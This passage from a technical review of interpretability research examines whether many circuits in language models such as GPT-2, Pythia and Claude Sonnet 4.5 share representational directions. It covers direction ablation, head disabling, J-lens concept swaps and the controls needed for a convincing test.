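The results for Pythia cannot show a selective effect, because the deletion damages prediction in general, including copying. It raises the loss on ordinary text by 8.1 to 9.7 nats. Models of this size usually start at around 2 to 3 nats, and guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the deletion makes them about as bad as guessing. Pythia-160m also predicted the second block poorly before the deletion, with an average loss of 9.79 nats. Its large induction gain therefore comes mainly from an extremely high loss of 28.15 nats in the first block.

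If many circuits share a direction, deleting it should damage many behaviours. We would therefore expect some harm to ordinary text, and Wang's search for a selective effect is in some tension with the idea of a plane that the whole model uses. In GPT-2 small, disabling a group of heads removes even more of the copying than deleting the plane does, but raises the loss on ordinary text by only 0.51 nats, compared with 1.6 nats for deleting the plane. This suggests that most of the damage from deleting the plane is to something other than copying. We cannot determine from the loss alone whether that damage occurs because other circuits read the plane or because the deletion leaves the stream in a state that never normally occurs.

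One way to reduce the second problem is to replace the amount in the plane with its average instead of zero:

x − VVᵀ(x − μ)

where μ is the average stream vector at that layer. Wang takes this precaution when disabling heads, because later components may rely on a head's constant average output, but not when deleting planes. It could matter a lot in Pythia-6.9B, where the positional plane has a large overlap with the outlier dimensions. As with the massive activations in Llama 2 7B, the model may need the average value there but not the variation around it. Since massive activations occur on only a few tokens, μ would have to be calculated separately for the first position.

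Random planes are a weak control for this kind of damage. In a stream 768 numbers wide, a random plane contains on average 2/768, or 0.26 per cent, of the stream vector's squared length, while a plane that contains a very large coordinate can contain most of it. A better control would be to remove planes that contain as much of the squared length as the tested plane but have a low total strength in the weights.

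Deleting random planes can also do damage. In GPT-Neo-125M, it destroyed 60 to 98 per cent of the induction gain, so Wang left this model out. The damage may occur because a single dimension holds 43 per cent of the variance in that model. If one coordinate has the value 1,000, it contributes about 36 to the component along a random direction whose cosine with it is 0.036. Removing that contribution changes the other 767 coordinates by a vector of length about 36, which could be longer than the vector they originally formed.

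In Pythia-160m, deleting the two bands with the largest eigenvalues, regardless of position, destroyed only 46 per cent of the gain. When Wang deleted three or four bands instead of two, the share of the gain destroyed rose by 12 to 14 percentage points in Pythia-2.8B and barely rose in the other two Pythia models, while the loss on ordinary text kept rising. Wang concludes that two dimensions are the minimum, but this check started at two, so one might be enough.

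### Disabling the components

We can also disable the components that are supposed to use a direction, instead of deleting the direction itself. To disable an attention head, Wang replaces its attention-weighted value z_h(t) at every position t with z̄_h, the average over many prompts and positions. The head then writes the same vector W_O z̄_h at every position in every prompt, so it passes on no information about the prompt.

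Wang applied this to the group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small that contains all five induction heads. Wang compared each set of heads with five random control sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

| Heads disabled | Number | Induction gain destroyed | Control median | Rise in text loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
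| Rest of the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| L4H11 and the rest | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

The grouping came from the weights alone, so this is a successful prediction. The group contains nearly everything the model needs for copying, including heads that a search for induction heads would miss.

The effects of disabling heads separately do not sum to the effect of disabling them together. L4H11 is the strongest writer to all five induction heads, but disabling it alone destroys only 1.9 per cent of the gain. Disabling the 24 other heads destroys 13.5 per cent, which is not clearly more than chance, since one of the control sets reached 36.1 per cent. Disabling all 25 destroys 72.9 per cent. Most likely, some of the 24 heads can take over from L4H11. Redundancy is even greater in GPT-2 medium and large, where disabling the five induction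 heads destroys less than 5 per cent of the gain. We therefore cannot conclude that a reader of a shared direction is unimportant just because disabling it has no effect.

The results in larger models are harder to interpret because the groups are so big. Disabling the 184 heads in GPT-2 large's group removes 108.5 per cent of the gain, so the loss ends up higher in the second block than in the first, but it also raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 443 of the 1,024 heads. Disabling it removes 97.1 per cent of the gain, while disabling 443 heads from outside the group removes only 2.9 per cent. Despite this contrast, we learn little about which connections matter from a group containing 43 per cent of all heads.

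Wang also tested the neurons whose write directions couple most strongly to the induction heads. In GPT-2 small, setting the top 100 to their average values destroyed less than 1 per cent of the gain. Doing the same to the top 1,000 destroyed 19.5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for matched random neurons, and raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.11 nats. Neurons chosen by their weights therefore contribute to copying, but the contribution is spread over hundreds of them.

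None of these experiments isolates a direction, because a head can write along 64 dimensions and disabling it removes what it writes in all of them. Deleting the plane stops copying in GPT-2 small, and so does disabling the group, but that does not show that the group communicates through the plane. One could test this by deleting the plane only from the inputs of the 30 heads, then only from the inputs of all the other heads.

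### Disabling the heads that relay the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on the broadcast heads of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 1 per cent of heads in the workspace layers that best copy J-lens vectors from one position to another. They set the outputs of these heads to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing five random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Normal model | Broadcast heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
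|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-lens tokens that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | all | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changes | none | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept | 0.54 | 0.09 | slightly above normal |

In the last test, the model must say whether it detects an implanted thought. To answer correctly, it has to carry the concept from the user's message to its reply. The large drop shows that it does this mainly through the broadcast heads. The model's ordinary predictions, by contrast, change very little.

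This result shows that the heads selected from the weights also matter in the running model, which makes the selection much more convincing. However, the evidence covers many J-lens vectors together and doesn't isolate the components that read any one of them. The random heads match the broadcast heads in number and layer, but not necessarily in how much they write to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues also set the heads' outputs to zero, which can disrupt the model more than replacing them with their averages.

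### Exchanging one concept for another

The most direct way to test whether many circuits read the same direction is to replace its content rather than delete it. If five behaviours fail after we delete a direction, they may all have depended on it, or the edit may have damaged the model in general. If we replace the content instead, we can predict a different new answer for each behaviour. A damaged model might stop answering "Paris", but we would not expect it to answer "Beijing" to one question and "Chinese" to another.

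Gurnee and colleagues do this with a swap in lens coordinates. Let v_s be the J-lens vector for the concept in the prompt and v_t the vector for its replacement. The two vectors are the columns of V, and the coordinates of a stream vector h are

c = V⁺h

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The edited vector is

h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two coordinates. Everything in h that is perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

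For example, let v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3.6, 0.8, 5). The coordinates of h along v_s and v_t are 3 and 1, because 3v_s + v_t = (3.6, 0.8, 0). Exchanging them gives v_s + 3v_t = (2.8, 2.4, 0), so the edited vector is (2.8, 2.4, 5). The pseudoinverse matters because J-lens vectors overlap. The dot product of h with v_t is 2.8, but 1.8 of that comes from the v_s component, so using dot products would make the replacement concept look almost as strong as the original.

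The researchers tested four kinds of concept: countries, months, animals and number words. For each kind, they wrote four prompts that ask different things about the concept, such as a country's capital, language or continent. They used four concepts of each kind, giving 12 ordered pairs to swap per kind and 192 trials across the 16 prompts. In each trial, they made the same swap at every token position over a band of middle layers, and counted the trial as a success if the correct answer for the new concept became the model's top prediction.

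| | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| Total | 76 of 192 |
| Total with the change doubled | 101 of 192 |

The swap rarely worked for animals but worked more often for months. When it failed, the model usually gave the original answer, and the new answer often appeared further down its list of likely answers. This suggests that the edit often moved the model toward the new answer but was too weak to change its output, which is consistent with the swap working better when the researchers doubled the edit.

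A direction is shared only if the same swap changes the answers to several prompts, which the success rate per trial doesn't directly measure. But only 6 of the 48 country trials failed, so at most 6 of the 12 pairs had a failure. For at least half of the pairs, the same edit correctly changed the answers to all four questions. This is strong evidence that several behaviours use one representation of the country.

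The swap is weaker evidence about how many components read that representation. All four questions ask for a fact about a country, so the model may begin answering them in the same way, for example with one head that copies the country to the end of the prompt. Because the swap changes every position and many layers at once, it cannot distinguish this from many heads and neurons each reading the vector. Repeating the swap at the input of one component at a time would help.

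Circuits may still read the J-lens vectors for number words despite this result. Swaps worked best for concepts whose J-lens vectors were already close to the stream vector by cosine similarity. Number words had the lowest similarity, so swapping them changed the stream vector little. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model either calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions that the J-lens does not find.

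Swaps of larger numbers did work in another experiment, in which Sonnet 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which is 49. Replacing the intermediate result 42 with 63 changed the answer to 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing the earlier result 21 with 63 changed it to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Later parts of the model therefore performed different operations on the same number, depending on which result it replaced. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition probably takes place outside the J-space.

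### Could the vector already contain the answer?

A J-lens vector for "France" might overlap with the vectors for "Paris" and "French". If so, swapping it for another country's vector could change the answers directly, without any circuit looking up the new country's capital or language.

Gurnee and colleagues used two-step questions to check whether swaps work only by inserting part of the answer. In a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the predicted answer in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then swapped either the intermediate concept or the final answer at different depths. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. If they had worked only by inserting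 part of the answer, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth. This depth comparison covers only successful trials, and the researchers did not report it for the 16 prompts about countries, months, animals and numbers.

Another group has tested removing J-lens directions from open models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares a Qwen model with Ouro and Huginn, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. When the direction for the concept in the question was removed, Qwen still gave 72 per cent of its original answers, Ouro 71 per cent and Huginn 61 per cent. Removing the direction for an unrelated word changed none of the answers.

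The contrast with the unrelated word shows that the particular direction matters. But most answers stayed correct, so either other directions also carry the concept or the model can restore what the edit removed. The paper reports evidence of restoration in the looped models, where a later pass through the layers could rebuild a single deleted direction but not a wider set. In Qwen, removing ten directions instead of one still left 64 per cent of answers correct, compared with 97 per cent for the control.

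### Behaviours that do not follow the swap

A swap can also show the limits of a direction's influence, as when the model kept writing in Spanish after the swap to French. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division with line length. The model had to continue a passage whose lines all ended at about the same column, state how many characters a line had, or give the first letter of that number.

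| Task | Numbers in the J-lens readings | Answer before and after swapping the forties for the sixties |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | none | same line length |
| Give the number of characters | at 20 positions | 46, then 65 |
| Give the first letter of the number | at more than 20 positions | F, then S |

All three tasks require the line length, so the model must use some other representation of it when it only has to break the line in the right place. The two null results have different explanations. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings but the model did not use it, while the line length did not appear at all when the model only had to continue the text, so there was nothing to swap.

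Even a single concept can have different uses at different layers. The researchers wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. They asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the concept's J-lens vector in the last part of the workspace made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it in the first part had almost no effect when the model was asked for the implied country, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. An equally large change to the vector of another concept of the same kind only slightly increased that likelihood.

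The early vector is therefore important for avoiding the word but not for saying it. If the researchers had tested only the naming task, they might have concluded that nothing important reads the early vector.

### Removing the J-space in fourteen tasks

Gurnee and colleagues also removed whatever was most active in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 worked on fourteen tasks. At each token position and layer, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the stream's projection onto each. They excluded vectors for the ten tokens to which the unedited model assigned the highest probability, so that the edit would not simply delete the answer. They applied this ablation over three ranges of layers, which they call light, medium and heavy.

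| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even with the heavy version | multiple-choice questions (MMLU), odd one out, finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), judging sentiment, judging grammar (CoLA) |
| Scores well below those of the smaller, unedited Haiku 4.5 | Caesar ciphers, analogies, summaries, trivia questions (TriviaQA), two-step questions, translation, sonnets |
| Larger without written working | maths problems (GSM8K), answered directly or with the steps written out |

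The heavy version of the ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero. The ablation changed the model's predictions much less often on ordinary text. The maths problems fit the same pattern, because a model that writes out its intermediate results does not have to keep them in the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results as a distinction between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. The form of the answer may also explain part of the difference. In the unaffected tasks, the model chooses from a few options or copies words from the prompt. In most of the affected tasks, it has to produce the answer itself, which leaves more room for mistakes. MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but only TriviaQA requires the model to produce the fact without seeing it among the options. The exclusion rule may also contribute, because it protects only words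 that the model is about to write. A translation or sonnet also depends on words planned for later, which the J-lens is designed to detect too.

The researchers acknowledge that it is not always obvious in advance which tasks need the J-space, and suggest that automatic processing could be defined as processing that does not need it. But then automatic tasks would survive the ablation by definition. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda gives a related warning that it is easy to read too much into analysis done after the results are known.

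The ablation removes a different set of vectors at each position, which is its main limitation as evidence for shared directions. The seven impaired tasks depend on the J-space, but they may use entirely different vectors within it. The swaps are better evidence that several behaviours depend on the same vector.

### Controls for a convincing test

A successful swap, like the edits to the inhibition channel, may work through a path that is normally unused. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a small network of three units. Units A and C both equal the input, and unit B is always zero. The output is C plus twice B, so A has no effect on it. An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1) and the output 1, while an input of 3 gives the state (3, 0, 3) and the output 3.

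Copying the component along the direction halfway between A and B from the second state into the first adds (1, 1, 0). The state becomes (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This matches the output for the second input, although the network normally computes that output only through C. The edit has used the difference in A to make B nonzero, though B is otherwise inactive. Copying both A and B in full gives (3, 0, 1), which leaves the output at 1.

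A useful check is to replace the entire activation at the same place and compare the effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) applies this check to an example from the 2023 paper. Patching a misleading direction in one MLP lowered the score difference between the two names in the IOI task by 46.7 per cent, but patching the whole MLP raised it by about 8 per cent. The check is not decisive, because a direction that the 2023 paper treated as genuine also had a larger effect than the full replacement. Some researchers also argue that effects through dormant paths can be meaningful.

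The 2023 paper recommends two further checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that later components cannot read and repeat the edit with the rest. If the effect is similar, that is evidence against the illusion. The second is to measure how much the readable part varies on real inputs, since a dormant part hardly varies. J-lens vectors pass a version of the second check for countries, because their readings change with the country in the prompt and swaps work best where the readings are strong.

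A convincing test that many circuits depend on a direction would combine several controls:

1. **Several behaviours, with different components.** The behaviours should have few heads or neurons in common, and the test should include at least one that the edit should leave unchanged.
2. **Predicted answers.** Each behaviour should change to a specific new answer chosen in advance, on prompts that played no part in choosing the direction or the strength of the edit.
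3. **Realistic values.** The new content should come from real prompts. For deletion, an average is usually safer than zero.
4. **Edits of equal size.** The comparison directions should be active on the same tokens, and the edits should change the stream by the same amount. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they removed J-space content while the model described experiences. They weakened other active directions by an equal amount, and only the J-space edit greatly reduced the experiential language. Matching the size does not rule out a dormant path, however, as *Whose Effect Is It?* points out.
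5. **Full replacement.** Replacing the whole activation at the same positions and layers shows whether the edit has an effect that the model's normal states do not produce.
6. **Separate readers.** Changing the direction at the input of one component at a time shows which components respond. Some should also be changed together, because one may compensate for another.
7. **A check for restoration.** Measuring the direction in later layers shows whether the model has written the original content back. If it has, the test should hold the edited value fixed.
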